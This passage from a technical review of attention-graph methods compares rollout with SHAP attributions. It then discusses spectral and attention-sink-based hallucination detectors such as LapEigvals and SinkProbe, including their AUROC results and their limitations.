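They then compared the rankings with approximate SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input variables according to how much each one changes it. On average over three training runs, the two methods shared 50–78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth, while two random rankings would share about 8%. But over all 72 variables, the rank correlation was close to zero.

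These results are compatible because 66 of the 72 variables are outside the top six. If two rankings agreed on which variables were in the top six but were otherwise random, their expected correlation would be only about 0.23. Rollout may therefore be useful for finding a few prominent variables in these models, but not for ordering the rest. The study used one group of patients, and Biccari and colleagues do not treat rollout as a faithful explanation of the predictions.

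### Detecting false answers

Attention graphs can be useful even if they don't explain a model's answer. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used them to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported answers. They suspected that bottlenecks in information flow might cause these errors, and the eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian can reveal bottlenecks.

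LapEigvals uses the Laplacian D − Â of each head, where D_ii is the average attention that token i receives from itself and later tokens. Under a causal mask this matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, D_ii − Â_ii. The method takes the largest eigenvalues from every head and layer, compresses them, and trains a logistic regression on them to tell false answers from correct ones. Another language model labels the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

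AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, LapEigvals had an AUROC of 0.889 on TriviaQA, 0.874 on HaluEvalQA, 0.830 on CoQA, 0.829 on TruthfulQA, 0.827 on NQ-Open and 0.791 on SQuADv2. A detector that used only each token's attention to itself scored lower on all six datasets.

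However, the formula for the eigenvalues doesn't support the bottleneck explanation. Each eigenvalue, D_ii − Â_ii, depends only on how much attention a token receives on average and how much it gives itself. Changing which later tokens attend to it, while keeping that average the same, would leave the eigenvalue unchanged, even if this created or removed a bottleneck.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz note that D_ii is essentially the sink score, a standard measure of how strongly a token acts as an attention sink. Their detector, SinkProbe, uses the largest sink scores directly, so it keeps the first token, which is often the strongest sink. LapEigvals tends to drop the first token because that token gives itself a weight of 1, which means its eigenvalue can never be above zero.

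The two methods had these AUROC scores with Mistral-Nemo, a model with 12 billion parameters:

| Dataset | LapEigvals | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 0.847 | 0.876 |
| TriviaQA | 0.860 | 0.878 |
| NQ-Open | 0.765 | 0.787 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.777 | 0.790 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.831 | 0.849 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.806 | 0.821 |

SinkProbe scored highest among the attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. Many of its leads were smaller than the variation between test splits, but a simpler statistic did at least as well, which suggests that the detectors respond mainly to sinks.

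*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) also uses spectral measures, to detect errors when AI agents call software tools, and *Geometry of Reason* (2026) uses them to recognise valid mathematical reasoning. Both treat the token features as signals on the attention graph, so they use information that Â alone does not contain.

### What the detectors respond to

A detector can score well for reasons unrelated to information flow. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) fed models the correct and false answers that three benchmarks supply. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. LapEigvals and SinkProbe classify answers that the models wrote themselves, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But attention statistics usually depend on length, so a detector should be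 tested on answers of similar length.

When Dahlem and colleagues controlled for length, their best graph measures still scored 0.62 to 0.84. However, the direction of the signal differed between datasets. False answers were associated with bottlenecks in the attention graph on HaluEval and with attention spread too widely on MedHallu. The scores apply only if the direction is already known, so a working detector would need labelled examples from each new setting.

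Dahlem and colleagues also prove that a measure based on singular values can't distinguish a head that moves information from token 1 to token 2 from one that moves it the other way, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values. They include LapEigvals among the methods with this limitation, but its formula does depend on direction. For an attention matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), LapEigvals gives eigenvalues of −0.05 and 0, while for the transpose it gives 0 and 0.4.

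Sinks distort singular values too. If 100 tokens all attend only to the first, Â has one singular value of 10 and the rest are zero. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026) point out in *Spectral Geometry of Attention* that this large value can look like a strong flow of information, although every token receives the same vector. They instead weight each token by the attention it receives. The largest singular value is then always 1 and corresponds to the pattern that all tokens share, while the others measure how well the head preserves differences between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this measure depended less on sinks and matched the variety of the heads' outputs more closely than ordinary singular values did. It still cannot determine the output, because even a head that preserves differences perfectly produces nearly identical outputs if the value vectors are nearly alike.

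The link between sinks and false answers is so far only a correlation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz found that SinkProbe relies mostly on sinks with large value vectors, which can change what the model computes. These sinks might contribute to errors or might just accompany difficult questions. The researchers propose changing the sinks while the model writes its answer, for example by switching off heads, and checking whether it makes fewer errors.
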